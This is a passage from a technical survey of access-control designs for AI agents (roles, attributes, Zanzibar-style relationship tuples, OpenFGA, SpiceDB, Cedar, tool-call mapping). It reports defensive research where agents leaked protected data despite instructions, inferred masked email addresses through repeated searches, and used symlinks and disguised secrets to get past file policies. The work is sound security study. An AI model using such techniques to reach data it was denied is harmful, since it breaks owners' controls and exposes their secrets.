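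There are two layers of policy. The owner of the data writes rules that set the maximum, and a second policy for each agent can only remove permissions. Under stated conditions, the authors prove that

allowed(owner policy + agent policy) ⊆ allowed(owner policy).

If the proxy permits a call, it can still narrow the request and remove records or fields from the result before the model reads it. For example, Helper might read the Acme case file without the password that a customer pasted into it.

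The researchers wrote 71 tasks for simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow, and ran them with four since-replaced models. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. Agents with six data-handling rules in their instructions failed in 57.6% of trials, and adding the proxy reduced this to 0.2%. Groups of related tasks differed in size, and when the researchers weighted each group equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points.

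The instructions reduced disclosure of protected data much more than they reduced the model's access to it. Exact protected values appeared in 3.7% of final answers with the instructions and 27.5% without them. But the data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials with the instructions, compared with 55.1% without them.

For tools that return data, allowing or denying whole calls and records is not enough. In a separate comparison with one model, these decisions alone prevented failure in 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%, masking other fields and limiting which ones the agent could change raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns such as passwords in free text raised it to 100%.

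With the proxy, agents completed the requested job in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1%, partly because the policy was meant to deny or hold 12 of the 71 jobs. Only five jobs should have passed through unchanged, too few to show how often such rules obstruct ordinary work. The paper reports no delay times. Its authors work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system.

### Folders inside folders

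Attribute rules are less convenient when access depends on how resources are connected. Suppose the case file is in a "complaints" folder inside the Acme folder. A rule that reads only the file's own attributes can't use the folder structure, so a program has to store the customer as an attribute of the file, for example file.account = Acme. If someone moves a folder with 10,000 files to another customer, the program must update 10,000 attributes, and some access decisions will be wrong until it finishes.

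Sharing has a similar problem. If Alice shares the case file with Bob, his permission to read it doesn't follow from any general fact about him. The system can add his name to an attribute such as file.shared_with, but that means keeping an access list on each file, which ABAC was supposed to make unnecessary. If Alice shares the file with a team that contains other teams, the system also has to expand all of those teams into names.

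How serious this is depends on the policy language. *Brain API* tried to express Cedar's published examples using simple rules that compare a field with a fixed value, a form taken from software that manages programs across many machines. These rules could express less than a quarter of the examples. In 24 of 35 statements, the obstacle was a comparison between attributes of two entities. Alice's refund rule also needs such a comparison, between the order's account and her list of accounts.

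Cedar can represent nested folders as a hierarchy of entities. Each entity can have parents, and the operator "in" tests whether one entity is below another at any depth. AWS arranges tool actions this way, so that a refund action also counts as a general tool-call action. A company could do the same with files, making the "complaints" folder the parent of the case file and the Acme folder the parent of "complaints". The rule could then permit reading anything in the Acme folder, and moving a folder would only change the link to its parent.

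This removes most of the copying, but someone still has to store the links and supply them to the engine, which doesn't store them itself. The hierarchy also has only one kind of link, so the company needs separate groups or attributes to distinguish people who may edit a folder from people who may only view it.

### Who can reach this file?

After a leak, an auditor may want to know everyone who could have read the case file. The rules describe who qualifies but don't list them. Hu and colleagues say that answering may require simulating a request for every known subject. In a company with 5,000 employees, that means 5,000 evaluations for one file. Finding every file that Alice can read among two million would take two million evaluations. If the rule depends on the time or the status of a case, the answer holds only for the moment of the simulation.

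Agents make the second question more common, because helper often needs to search for a document before it can read it. A technique called partial evaluation can avoid checking every file. The engine fills in what it knows, namely that Alice is asking, that she is on the support team and that she wants to read. What remains is a condition on the unknown file:

file.account ∈ {Acme, Birch}

A database can use this condition as a search filter and return only the matching files. Millstone and colleagues' proxy similarly adds the policy's conditions to the agent's query.

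The two conditions have to combine correctly. Suppose helper searches for files that are "urgent or recent", and the proxy adds "and account = Acme" without brackets. Most databases would read this as "urgent, or both recent and in Acme", and return urgent files from every customer. Millstone and colleagues therefore require a connector to deny the call if it can't guarantee that both conditions apply. Their simulated database broke this requirement in 116 trials, and in 65 of those it returned results from too wide a search. Excluding all 116 trials barely changed the main result.

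A correct filter can still reveal information. In one trial, the proxy hid customers' email addresses but still let the agent search by them. The agent searched for one fragment of an address after another, and the number of matches was enough to work out some of what the proxy had hidden.

Partial evaluation can also help the auditor. When the file is known but the person isn't, the remaining condition is that the person belongs to the support team and has Acme among their accounts. The company can search its staff records for people who meet that condition, but only if those attributes are stored in a searchable database. The auditor can't search for an attribute that exists only in a login token, such as the device someone is using.

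## Relationship-based access control and the Zanzibar design

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) stores facts such as "Alice handles Acme" and "the case file is in the complaints folder" as links in a graph. It easily handles nested folders and shared files, which are awkward for attribute rules.

### ReBAC before Zanzibar

Many developers first learn about ReBAC through Zanzibar, the system that decides who can open what in Google Drive, YouTube and other Google products. The idea is more than a decade older than Google's 2019 paper on Zanzibar. Carrie Gates coined the term in *Access Control Requirements for Web 2.0 Security and Privacy*, which appears in IEEE's programme for a May 2007 workshop. Gates had social websites in mind and called for access control "based on interpersonal relationships".

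A year earlier, Carminati, Ferrari and Perego (2006) had proposed a model for such sites in *Rule-Based Access Control for Social Networks*. Their *Enforcing Access Control in Web-based Social Networks* (2009) describes rules based on a relationship's type, depth and trust level. A rule might open a photo album to anyone at most two "friend" links away with a trust level of at least 0.7. The person requesting access has to supply a proof that they qualify.

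Fong (2011) argued in *Relationship-Based Access Control* that the model was useful well beyond social networks, and used health records as the test case. A role is a property of one person, whereas "treating doctor" connects a doctor to a particular patient. Fong regards a parameterised role such as manager(john) as a way of encoding a relationship, and the refund-handler(Acme) role in the Acme example can be read the same way. A system can also chain relationships, for example by using stored "friend" links to find friends of friends.

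Fong writes policies in a modal logic, a language for describing what is reachable from a given point in a graph. Here the starting point is the resource's owner. The formula ⟨parent⟩ a is true if the requester is the owner's parent, and ⟨parent⟩⟨parent⟩ a is true if the requester is the owner's grandparent. To check a formula, the system follows one link for each operator and then tests whether it has reached the requester.

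Fong's model also places relationships in contexts, which have no equivalent in Zanzibar. A context can be a hospital, a medical case or a single treatment. When a case ends, the system removes its context and every relationship recorded there, so a doctor who had access only through that case loses that access.

Several other models followed, including one that Sellwood (2017) designed for general computing systems. Google's paper *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) didn't use the term ReBAC, and it said that most elements of the design had roots in earlier research. It contributed a compact design that Google had already run for more than five years, with over two trillion stored relationships. AuthZed's *Google Zanzibar* credits the paper with making ReBAC popular, which seems fair.

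### Relation tuples and usersets

Zanzibar stores each relationship as a relation tuple with three parts:

object#relation@user

For example, `account:acme#handler@user:alice` means that Alice is a handler of the Acme account. Here, `account` is the object's type, which Google calls a namespace.

The last part of a tuple can also be a userset, the set of all users who have a given relation to a given object. The tuple `folder:acme#viewer@account:acme#handler` lets everyone who handles Acme view the Acme folder. If Carol takes over the account from Alice, an administrator changes who handles Acme and doesn't need to change the folder's permissions.

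Tuples also define groups. The tuple `team:support#member@team:refunds#member` makes everyone on the refunds team a member of the support team, and the refunds team may contain other teams. Pang and colleagues use one format for groups and access lists, which earlier systems often stored in different formats.

Some tuples connect two objects, such as `document:case-file#parent@folder:complaints`. This tuple gives nobody access by itself, because the system also needs a rule about what a parent folder means. It also doesn't quite fit the paper's grammar, which allows only a user or a userset in the last position. Oso, a competitor, points out in *Google Zanzibar Isn't Flexible* that Google had to stretch the grammar within its own paper. OpenFGA and SpiceDB, two open-source systems based on the paper, allow an ordinary object there.

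### Rewrite rules

If every editor of a document should also be able to view it, the company could store a second tuple for each editor. With two million documents, that would be wasteful and hard to change. Zanzibar instead has rewrite rules, which derive one userset from others. A company writes them once for each type of object. Each rule combines up to three kinds of building block, which the paper calls leaves:

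| Leaf | Whom it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| this | Users in the stored tuples for this relation, including members of any usersets named there | People with whom someone has shared the document |
| computed userset | Users with another relation to the same object | The document's editors |
| tuple-to-userset | Users with a given relation to a connected object | Viewers of the document's parent folder |

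A rule can combine leaves with union, intersection and exclusion. Union accepts anyone in either set. The company could use intersection to require that a viewer handles the account and has completed privacy training. It could use exclusion to keep out an employee whose brother runs Acme, even though the employee's team can view the folder.

Google added tuple-to-userset after the original design so that its services could represent a hierarchy with one tuple for each parent-child link. The services can also change what a folder passes on to its contents by editing a rule, without rewriting the tuples. The rule applies to every folder in the company, so if a developer accidentally lets a folder's viewers edit the documents in it, the mistake affects all of them.

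### A schema for the Acme folder

The following schema uses the notation in OpenFGA's *Configuration Language*. The square brackets correspond to "this" and also limit what kinds of user or object a tuple may name. The phrase "viewer from parent" is a tuple-to-userset.

```
model
  schema 1.1

type user

type account
  relations
    define handler: [user]

type folder
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
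    define viewer: [user, account#handler] or viewer from parent

type document
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define editor: [user]
    define viewer: [user] or editor or viewer from parent
```

The company then stores six tuples:

```
document:case-file#parent@folder:complaints
folder:complaints#parent@folder:acme
folder:acme#viewer@account:acme#handler
account:acme#handler@user:alice
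document:case-file#viewer@user:bob
document:case-file#editor@user:dana
```

The case file is in the complaints folder, which is in the Acme folder. Alice has shared the file with Bob, and Dana can edit it. No tuple connects Alice directly to the file.

### How a check works

A check is the query "does this user have this relation to this object?" For a relation with no rewrite rule, Pang and colleagues define it recursively. CHECK(U, object#relation) is true exactly when

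- the store contains the tuple object#relation@U, or
- the store contains a tuple object#relation@U′, where U′ is a userset and CHECK(U, U′) is true.

A user passes the basic check if they are named directly or belong to a named set. Rewrite rules add further tests. For a computed userset, the engine checks another relation on the same object. For a tuple-to-userset, it finds the connected objects and checks the user against each. The rules combine these tests using union ("or"), intersection ("and") and exclusion ("and not").

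When helper calls read_document(case-file), the enforcement point asks for CHECK(user:alice, document:case-file#viewer):

| Question | What the engine finds | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Is Alice a viewer of the case file? | Bob is a stored viewer and Dana is an editor; the parent is the complaints folder | Check the complaints folder |
| Is Alice a viewer of the complaints folder? | No stored viewers; the parent is the Acme folder | Check the Acme folder |
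| Is Alice a viewer of the Acme folder? | Everyone who handles Acme is a viewer | Check who handles Acme |
| Does Alice handle Acme? | The store contains account:acme#handler@user:alice | True |

The rules on this path use only "or", so one successful branch is enough at each level. The last answer makes Alice a viewer of the Acme folder, then of the complaints folder, then of the case file, so the engine allows the call. This check covers only what Alice may read, and the system must also decide whether helper may use her access.

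If someone moves the complaints folder to another customer's folder, the company replaces one tuple, however many files the complaints folder contains.

The same approach can handle the order that Alice shouldn't refund. The company adds an "order" type that links to an account, and a rule that gives refund rights to whoever handles that account. Alice can refund order-88 because she handles Acme's account, but she can't refund order-91 because she doesn't handle that customer. One rule covers all 40 accounts, although each order still needs a tuple that links it to its account.

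Zanzibar evaluates the branches of a check at the same time and cancels the rest once one determines the result. Denials therefore tend to take more work than approvals. For a user with no connection to Acme, the engine must try every branch before returning false.

### Read, Expand and Watch

Zanzibar also has queries that return more than a yes or no. One of these, Read, returns stored tuples without applying the rewrite rules. A Read of the case file's viewers returns only Bob, so an auditor could mistake the result for a full list.

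Expand does apply the rules. For the case file's viewers, it returns a tree of sets joined by union, intersection or exclusion. The leaves are individual users or further usersets, such as the handlers of Acme, which the auditor can expand in turn. With this tree, the auditor can find out who could have read a leaked file more directly than by simulating a request for every employee.

Watch streams changes to the tuples in time order. A search service can use it to keep its own index of permissions up to date. Each response includes a marker of the service's position in the stream, so the service can resume from there after an interruption.

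In the Zanzibar paper, Pang and colleagues describe no query that lists every document a given user can read. They mention that Google's services use Expand to build search indexes that respect permissions, and that services such as Drive run tens to hundreds of checks for a single page of search results.

### Deep and wide groups

Following links works well when the graph around the object is small, but it takes a lot of computation when groups contain many other groups. Suppose a folder is open to a group called all-staff, which contains 20 groups, each of which contains 20 more, each of which contains another 20. That makes 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 groups below all-staff. A simple recursive check has to search every one before it can deny access to someone who isn't in any of them.

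For types of object with this problem, Google uses an index called Leopard, which works out the paths between groups in advance. It stores two kinds of set:

- MEMBER2GROUP(U) contains the groups that list user U as a direct member.
- GROUP2GROUP(G) contains every group below group G, at any depth.

To find out whether Alice belongs to all-staff through one of its subgroups, Leopard tests whether

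MEMBER2GROUP(Alice) ∩ GROUP2GROUP(all-staff) ≠ ∅.

If Alice is a direct member of three groups, the first set has three elements and the second has 8,420. Leopard keeps both sets sorted, so the number of lookups depends on the size of the smaller set, which here means about three lookups instead of thousands. Google's servers typically responded in under 150 microseconds.

Leopard reduces the work needed for checks by doing more work when tuples change. If an administrator moves one large group into another, Leopard may have to update tens of thousands of index entries. It periodically rebuilds its main index from a snapshot of the tuples and uses Watch to add a layer of recent changes. Without that layer, someone an administrator had just removed could still get access through an outdated index.

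Leopard speeds up membership checks for nested groups, but it doesn't speed up every rule. AuthZed's *Schema Language* warns about rules that require a user to belong to all of an object's groups, because the engine has to load every group.

### How OpenFGA and SpiceDB differ from the paper

Google has never released Zanzibar, so other companies that want this design use systems modelled on it. Two such systems are SpiceDB, which AuthZed develops, and OpenFGA, the basis of a hosted service sold by the identity company Auth0. Both keep the tuples and the recursive check, and work with databases other than Google's.

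| | Zanzibar paper | OpenFGA | SpiceDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored users | this | `[user]` | A named relation |
| Users from a connected object | tuple-to-userset | `viewer from parent` | `parent->view` |
| Union, intersection, exclusion | Same names | `or`, `and`, `but not` | `+`, `&`, `-` |
| What can this user reach? | No such query | ListObjects | LookupResources |
| Who can reach this object? | Expand, as a tree | ListUsers | LookupSubjects |

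OpenFGA stays closer to the paper's schema. It uses the word "relation" both for links that someone stores and for access that the engine works out. SpiceDB separates them, so that a relation is always stored and a permission is always computed. In SpiceDB, the last line of the Acme schema would become something like:

`permission view = direct_viewer + editor + parent->view`

AuthZed recommends that applications check only permissions. A team can then change how it computes "view" without changing every application that checks it. In OpenFGA, a team can get much the same effect by defining a relation such as can_view without square brackets, so that nobody can assign it directly.

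SpiceDB and OpenFGA also handle one modelling mistake differently. A developer might record a document's parent as "the members of this group" instead of the group itself, and then write a rule that follows the parent link. SpiceDB accepts the schema but ignores "the members of" and checks the group, because, according to AuthZed, finding all the members during every check could take an extremely large amount of computation. OpenFGA rejects the schema with an error, which seems safer, because a developer might not notice that SpiceDB is applying a different rule from the one they intended.

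SpiceDB evaluates `reader + writer & admin` as `(reader + writer) & admin`, whereas many programmers would expect `&` to be evaluated first. If they write the rule with that order in mind, SpiceDB will refuse readers who aren't administrators. This mistake only blocks people who should have had access, but someone still has to work out why. Brackets avoid the problem.

### Listing what Alice can reach

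An agent often has to find a document before it can read it, so list queries matter more for agents than Zanzibar's designers had reason to expect. Auth0's *Inside OpenFGA's Improved ListObjects Algorithm* (2026) describes how OpenFGA answers them. A list query starts at the user and works toward the documents, the reverse of a check.

For Alice, the engine first finds that she handles Acme. It then looks for folders that Acme's handlers can view and finds the Acme folder. Inside that folder it finds the complaints folder, which contains the case file. It doesn't need to check the files of customers Alice has no connection with.

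Intersection and exclusion make this harder. For an intersection, such as requiring viewers to have also completed privacy training, the engine can't return a document until it has the results from both sides. For an exclusion, written "but not", it has to hold its candidates until it has determined which to remove. Circular links can also make a simple program loop forever, for example when each of two folders is listed as the other's parent. OpenFGA therefore discards repeats and tracks unfinished work to tell when it's done.

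OpenFGA's *Perform a List Objects call* warns that performance varies "drastically" with the schema, the number of tuples and the relations involved, so response time is hard to predict. OpenFGA's *Relationship Queries* recommends List Objects for filtering small collections. Auth0 FGA, the hosted version, returns only what it finds within three seconds, so a list can be incomplete.

Software errors can have the same effect. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-65111* describes a bug in SpiceDB before version 1.47.1 in which LookupResources could leave out results for certain schemas, although other queries calculated permissions correctly. An incomplete list doesn't reveal anything to the wrong person, but if the case file is missing from helper's list, helper may tell Alice it doesn't exist, and neither of them has an obvious way to notice the mistake.

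### Amounts and times

Like plain roles, the plain tuples in Google's Zanzibar paper can't enforce the 200-dollar limit. A tuple is either in the store or not, and a check takes only a user, a relation and an object. AuthZed's claim that chains of relationships alone can model every other form of authorization, including ABAC, is therefore too strong if it refers to these tuples.

Plain tuples can't express time limits either. If Alice's access should end when the Acme case closes, a program has to delete the tuple at that moment, and if the program fails, the access continues. OpenFGA and SpiceDB let a company attach a condition to a tuple, which makes the decision depend on attributes again.

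### Keeping two copies in step

An attribute engine can look up the account for order-88 in the order database when the call arrives. A Zanzibar check follows only the tuples in its own store, so every relationship that affects access must be stored there, even if another system already records it. The document store contains the location of the case file to display the folder, and the tuple store contains it again for permissions. If the company has two million documents, it needs at least two million parent tuples.

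Following chains of links in the tuple store avoids some of the copying that simple attribute rules need. Bui, Stoller and Li (2018), in *Greedy and Evolutionary Algorithms for Mining Relationship-Based Access Control Policies*, give the example of a user who belongs to a department, which belongs to a college. A system that can follow links finds the user's college through the department, so the college doesn't have to be stored with each user. But if the user changes department, the tuple store still has to be updated from the personnel system.

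Suppose someone filed the case file under Acme by mistake, and Alice moves it to Birch's folder. The document store saves the new location, but the program responsible for the tuples crashes before updating them. People who handle only Acme can still read the file, and people who handle only Birch can't.

As with attributes, missing data is more dangerous in a prohibition than in a permission. If the program fails to store a "blocked" tuple, the person the company meant to keep out gets access.

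If the program crashes and loses track of the second write, it can't retry it. A common solution is for the document store to save the new location and a note of the pending tuple change in one transaction, so that it records either both or neither. Another program then sends the change to the tuple store, retrying until it succeeds. The company can also compare the two stores every night and repair any differences. Permissions are still out of date for a while after each change, but no update is lost.

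Two programs may also change the permissions on the same file at once. Pang and colleagues describe a "lock" tuple for each object that prevents one program from undoing the other's work. A program reads all of the object's tuples, prepares its changes, and submits them on the condition that no other program has modified the lock tuple since the read. If one has, the program starts again.

The company could instead make the tuple store the only record of some relationships, such as who belongs to which team. This removes the second copy, but every application that needs the team list then depends on the permission system. This approach works less well for facts such as an order's account, which the order database has to store anyway.

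Because tuples are updated to match the application's data, an ordinary tool can change permissions, much as update_order could change an attribute. If helper uses a move_document tool to move the case file into a folder the whole company can view, the synchronization program will update the parent tuple, and every employee can then read the file. To prevent this, the company has to treat the move as sharing and check whether Alice may share the file with everyone who can view the new folder.

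## Which facts each model can hold, and how engines mix them

None of the three models in its plain form naturally represents every fact in the Acme complaint, so several policy engines let a company mix them.

The table compares the plain form of each model, with no parameters on roles, no hierarchy of entities for attribute rules, and no conditions on tuples. "Natively" means the model can represent the fact directly. "By encoding" means someone can restate the fact as roles, attributes or links, usually with extra work. "Not at all" means another program has to make that part of the decision.

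| Fact | RBAC | ABAC | ReBAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent type | Natively | Natively | By encoding |
| Agent instance | By encoding | Natively | Natively |
| User | By encoding | Natively | Natively |
| Team | Natively | Natively | Natively |
| Ownership | By encoding | Natively | Natively |
| Folder nesting | By encoding | By encoding | Natively |
| Amount | Not at all | Natively | Not at all |
| Time | By encoding | Natively | By encoding |
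| Task | By encoding | Natively | Natively |
| Approval | By encoding | Natively | By encoding |
| Origin of an argument | Not at all | By encoding | Not at all |

RBAC has to encode the user as a role because its formula depends only on the roles active in a session. Permitting something to Alice alone takes a role that only she holds, and the same is true for one running copy of an agent. In a graph, each copy can have its own links, and OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* recommends giving agents their own identities so that checks and list queries work for them as they do for users. An agent's type fits a role better than a single copy does. A graph has to turn the type into a link by putting all agents of that type in a group, which is how *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes encoding roles.

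Amounts and times are both numbers to compare with a limit, but a refund's amount is unknown until the model writes the call. Times are predictable, so a program can switch roles on and off on a schedule. With OpenFGA, an application can also send the time with an access check as a temporary tuple.

A manager's approval might cover one refund of 250 dollars on order-88. A temporary role or tuple can record the operation and the order, but only an attribute rule can compare the approved amount with the amount in the call. Another program still has to mark the approval as used. A task can be represented as an attribute or as an object in a graph, but neither model produces the record of what Alice asked for.

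The origin of an argument is the hardest fact to supply. "Order-91" looks the same whether it came from the order database or from a stranger's email. An attribute rule can test a label such as source = order database, but another system has to track the value from step to step and attach the label. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that do this. CaMeL runs the agent's plan in an interpreter that tracks which values depend on which, and Fides carries confidentiality and integrity labels through the agent's work.

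### Conditions and caveats

A condition is a test attached to a relation tuple, and the tuple counts only if the test holds at check time. In an example from OpenFGA, Anne gets access to a document for ten minutes. The tuple stores when the grant began and how long it lasts, the check supplies the current time, and the engine tests whether

current_time < grant_time + grant_duration.

As Ibrahim and Li put it, a condition only switches a link on or off. It can compare 180 with 200, but it can't determine whose order is being refunded, which has to come from the links.

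SpiceDB calls its conditions caveats. Both engines combine the values stored with a tuple and those sent with a request, and if the two conflict, the stored value wins. If Alice's tuple contains limit = 200 and a request sends limit = 5,000, the engine still uses 200. But if someone forgot to store the limit, the engine uses whatever limit the request supplies.

If a request leaves out a value that a condition needs, the query to OpenFGA fails. SpiceDB instead returns a third result, besides permission and no permission, called "conditional permission". It lists the missing values so that the caller can supply them and query again (AuthZed's *Caveats*). But a developer who treats every result except "no permission" as a yes would allow a refund even when the request leaves out the amount.

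SpiceDB also can't store two tuples that differ only in their caveats, so Alice can't have one tuple with a 200-dollar limit for most of the year and another with a 500-dollar limit for December. The company has to write both cases into one caveat or create a second relation.

### Tuples sent with the request

OpenFGA also accepts whole tuples with a request. It treats these contextual tuples as if they were in the store, then discards them. OpenFGA's *Contextual Tuples* recommends them to avoid duplicating some data in the store. For example, if Alice's login token lists her teams, the gateway can turn the list into tuples such as `team:support#member@user:alice`, and nobody has to copy the staff directory. A request can contain at most 100 contextual tuples, which is enough for one person's teams but not for a large folder tree.

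Contextual tuples follow the opposite rule for conflicts: if one has the same user, relation and object as a stored tuple, the engine ignores the stored one. Suppose the store limits Alice's refunds on Acme to 200 dollars. A caller who can add contextual tuples could send the same tuple with a limit of 5,000 dollars, and the engine would apply that limit. The caller could also send a tuple that gives Alice an account she has never handled. OpenFGA checks that contextual tuples fit the schema, but not that they are true. The gateway therefore has to build them from sources it trusts, and helper's software must not be able to add its own.

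### Entity hierarchies in Cedar

Cedar comes at the problem from the other side, adding relationships to a language of rules. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, show all three models in one to-do list application:

- `principal in Team::"admin"` tests a role.
- `resource.owner == principal` compares attributes.
- `principal in resource.readers` tests a relationship.

The application gives every list its own group of readers and group of editors. When Andrew shares a list with the interns, the application puts the interns' team inside the list's group of readers. Aaron, an intern, can then read the list.

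Cutler and colleagues also rewrote two OpenFGA models in Cedar, so the two languages overlap a good deal. On randomly generated inputs, Cedar's engine was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA, though most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which uses Cedar widely. The engine's running time is also only part of the delay, because the application has to gather all the relevant groups and folders and send them to Cedar with every request. Amazon's hosted version accepts at most 99 direct and indirect parents for each user or resource (AWS's *EntityItem*), and an employee of a large company could well belong to more groups than that.

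### The refund decision in full

A mixed design can give each part of the refund rule to the model that suits it. Helper's role is a ceiling, so it can use only the tools on its role's list, whatever Alice may do. A relationship connects Alice to the order's account. A condition on that relationship limits the amount and requires an open case. In OpenFGA's notation, the schema could be:

```
model
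  schema 1.1

type user
type agent

type role
  relations
    define holder: [agent]

type tool
  relations
    define caller: [role#holder]

type team
  relations
    define member: [user]

type account
  relations
    define team: [team]
    define refunder: [user with refund_terms]
    define can_refund: refunder and member from team

type order
  relations
    define account: [account]
    define can_refund: can_refund from account

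condition refund_terms(amount: int, limit: int, case_open: bool) {
  amount <= limit && case_open
}
```

The store contains these tuples:

```
tool:issue_refund#caller@role:complaint-settler#holder
role:complaint-settler#holder@agent:helper
team:support#member@user:alice
account:acme#team@team:support
account:acme#refunder@user:alice    (refund_terms, limit = 200)
order:order-88#account@account:acme
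order:order-91#account@account:delta
```

When helper calls issue_refund(order-88, 180 dollars), the gateway takes the amount from the call and looks up the case in the case system. It then runs two checks and lets the refund through only if both are true:

- CHECK(agent:helper, tool:issue_refund#caller)
- CHECK(user:alice, order:order-88#can_refund), with amount = 180 and case_open = true

Both checks assume the gateway has already established that helper is working for Alice. The first passes because helper holds a role that may call the tool. For the second, the engine follows order-88 to the Acme account, where it finds that Alice is on the support team and has a refunder tuple. The tuple counts because its condition holds.

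Now suppose Alice also uses an agent named "drafter", which writes replies to customers and has a role without the refund tool. The design stops three bad calls in three different places:

| Call | Role | Relationship | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helper: issue_refund(order-88, 180 dollars) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Allow |
| drafter: issue_refund(order-88, 180 dollars) | **Fails:** drafter's role lacks the tool | Would pass | Would pass | Deny |
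| helper: issue_refund(order-91, 180 dollars) | Passes | **Fails:** no path from Alice to Delta's orders | Not reached | Deny |
| helper: issue_refund(order-88, 250 dollars) | Passes | Link exists | **Fails:** 250 is more than 200 | Deny |

With five types of agent, the company needs five agent roles instead of 720 combined ones, plus a refunder tuple for each person and account. The refunder relation is separate from the handler relation that lets Alice read Acme's folder. If the company had put the condition on "handler", every request to read a file would need a refund amount.

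A company can write the same rule in Cedar, but three separate permit policies for the role, the account and the amount would allow too much. One matching permit is enough in Cedar, so any refund under 200 dollars would go through, whoever the order belonged to. All three tests could go into one permit, although Cedar's design guide warns that single policies that mix its patterns are "at best confusing and at worst error prone". The company could instead permit refunds by account and amount, and add a second policy that forbids them for any agent without the right role.

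*How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error, so missing data can disable this prohibition, as it can the one for fraud holds. The rule therefore has to check that the request names an agent before it checks the agent's role. Cedar's validator can catch a missing check if the schema marks the agent field as optional.

### Turning a call into a resource and an action

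The engine received a question about order-88, but helper sent only a tool name and some arguments. A component has to work out which resource the call concerns and what the call would do to that resource before any of the models can apply.

When an agent calls a tool to open a file, either the tool or the file can reasonably be treated as the resource. In the OpenID AuthZEN mailing list's *Updated COAZ proposal*, a participant contrasts two checks a server could make on a call to a get_file tool. The server could check whether the user may call get_file, with the file's path as extra information, or whether the user may read the file itself. If the tool is the resource, a relationship engine has no file from which to start following links, and the company has to repeat its file rules for every tool that can open a file.

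Stacklok's *Authorization policy reference*, for software that runs MCP servers, maps calls to tools. In AgentCore, the resource is always the gateway, and a company can't define new entity types, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. Its rules can therefore check a role and an amount but can't represent accounts and orders as a hierarchy. COAZ, the mapping for MCP tools that Tulshibagwale and Olivier proposed, can name the business object as the resource, which in one of their examples is the customer whose number appears in the call's arguments. COAZ is now a working group draft at the OpenID Foundation.

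Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, have the application's developer write this translation as code. A "permission function" takes the tool's name and the actual arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. For a calendar, the resources form a tree of years, months and days. If an agent asks for events from January 1 to February 15, the function can return those 46 days or round up to two whole months. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted from what the call needs:

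resource_difference(need, have) → remaining.

AC4A checks the call against each grant in turn and allows it only if the grants together cover everything the call needs. If a call reads data for January and February but the agent has permission to read only January, AC4A would deny the call because no grant covers February.

This works across tools, because a grant for January covers every tool that reads January. It's less suited to amounts. Sharma and Grossman note that a 200-dollar limit on purchases would need its own resource, "checkout under 200 USD", in addition to the ordinary checkout. They plan to add comparisons.

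### When the call touches something else

AC4A cannot tell whether the permission function is right. If the function reports that a call needs only January's events but the tool reads through mid-February, AC4A checks for access to January and allows the call. The agent then gets two weeks of events that the user never meant to share, even though the rule is correct and AC4A applied it correctly, because the function reported the wrong resource.

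Such mistakes are easy to make. A sample function in the paper infers the action from words in the tool's name, such as "create" or "update", and treats anything else as reading, so a tool called delete_event would need only read permission. For agents that use a web browser, AC4A hides parts of the page, but anything the developer hasn't mapped stays visible. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these mappings the system's most significant practical limitation.

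Zhou and Zhang state the general requirement. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) everything those controls allow to happen. If α translates these effects into the policy's terms, then

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

where ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. They suggest that each tool come with an "effect contract", which lists the data it may read, the places it may send that data and the changes it may make. Someone would have to keep the contract up to date, because a tool can start forwarding data to an outside company without changing its name or arguments.

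Even a correct translation can fail if the name later points to something else. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many attacks on coding agents to this problem. For example, a rule might protect a password file named .env. If an agent asks to read config.txt, and config.txt is a link to .env, a check on the name approves the request and the operating system opens the password file.

Commey's system, ZTAC, puts a broker between the agent and the computer. The broker finds the file that the name leads to, applies the policy to that file, and checks when opening it that it has reached the same one. A person's approval also applies to the file, not its name. Commey added this after finding a flaw in an early version. After a reviewer approved reading a harmless certificate through a link, the agent could point the link at the password file and use the same approval to read it.

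In a test with 74 scripted attacks, a list of permitted tools and commands let 66 succeed. ZTAC let 2 succeed and held 14 for a person to review. Both attacks that got past ZTAC disguised a secret and sent it to an address the policy allowed. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations but only 4 of 7 workflows. Commey wrote both the system and the attacks, so real attackers may do better, but the gap is large.

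Refunds have the same weakness if the gateway reads "88" as an order number and the refund service reads it as an invoice number. In the equivalent of Commey's fix, the gateway would look up the order and pass its unique internal identifier to the refund service, which would confirm that the order still belongs to Acme before paying.

### Who may refund order-88?

With plain tuples, an auditor could get a list of names. In the mixed design, the answer for Alice is yes, but only up to 200 dollars, while the case is open, and through an agent with the right role. SpiceDB's list queries can mark a result as conditional, but to find out what the condition depends on here, the auditor has to read the schema, the tuples, the case system and the mapping that turned the call into a question about an order.

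Explaining a refusal also takes more work. The check on Alice returns false both for order-91 and for 250 dollars on order-88. To tell her which part failed, the gateway could repeat the check with an amount of zero. If that passes, the amount was the problem.

Mixing also makes it easier to store the same fact in two places. Suppose the company copies each person's refund limit from the staff directory into the tuples. If it then raises Alice's limit from 200 to 250 dollars and updates only the directory, the gateway may send 250 with the request, but the engine will use the stored 200 without reporting the conflict. The company could keep the limits only in the directory, but the engine would then depend on the request for the limit, and anyone able to alter the request could raise it.

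The engines also become more complicated. OSV's *CVE-2025-49011* describes a bug in SpiceDB before version 1.44.2 that could make the engine deny a request it should have allowed. The bug could appear when a check followed links to other objects and several of the branches had caveats. Users who couldn't yet upgrade had to avoid putting caveats on the links that a rule follows from one object to another, such as the link from an order to its account. The refund design already avoids this, because its condition is on the link between the account and Alice.

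## What formal results say about expressive power

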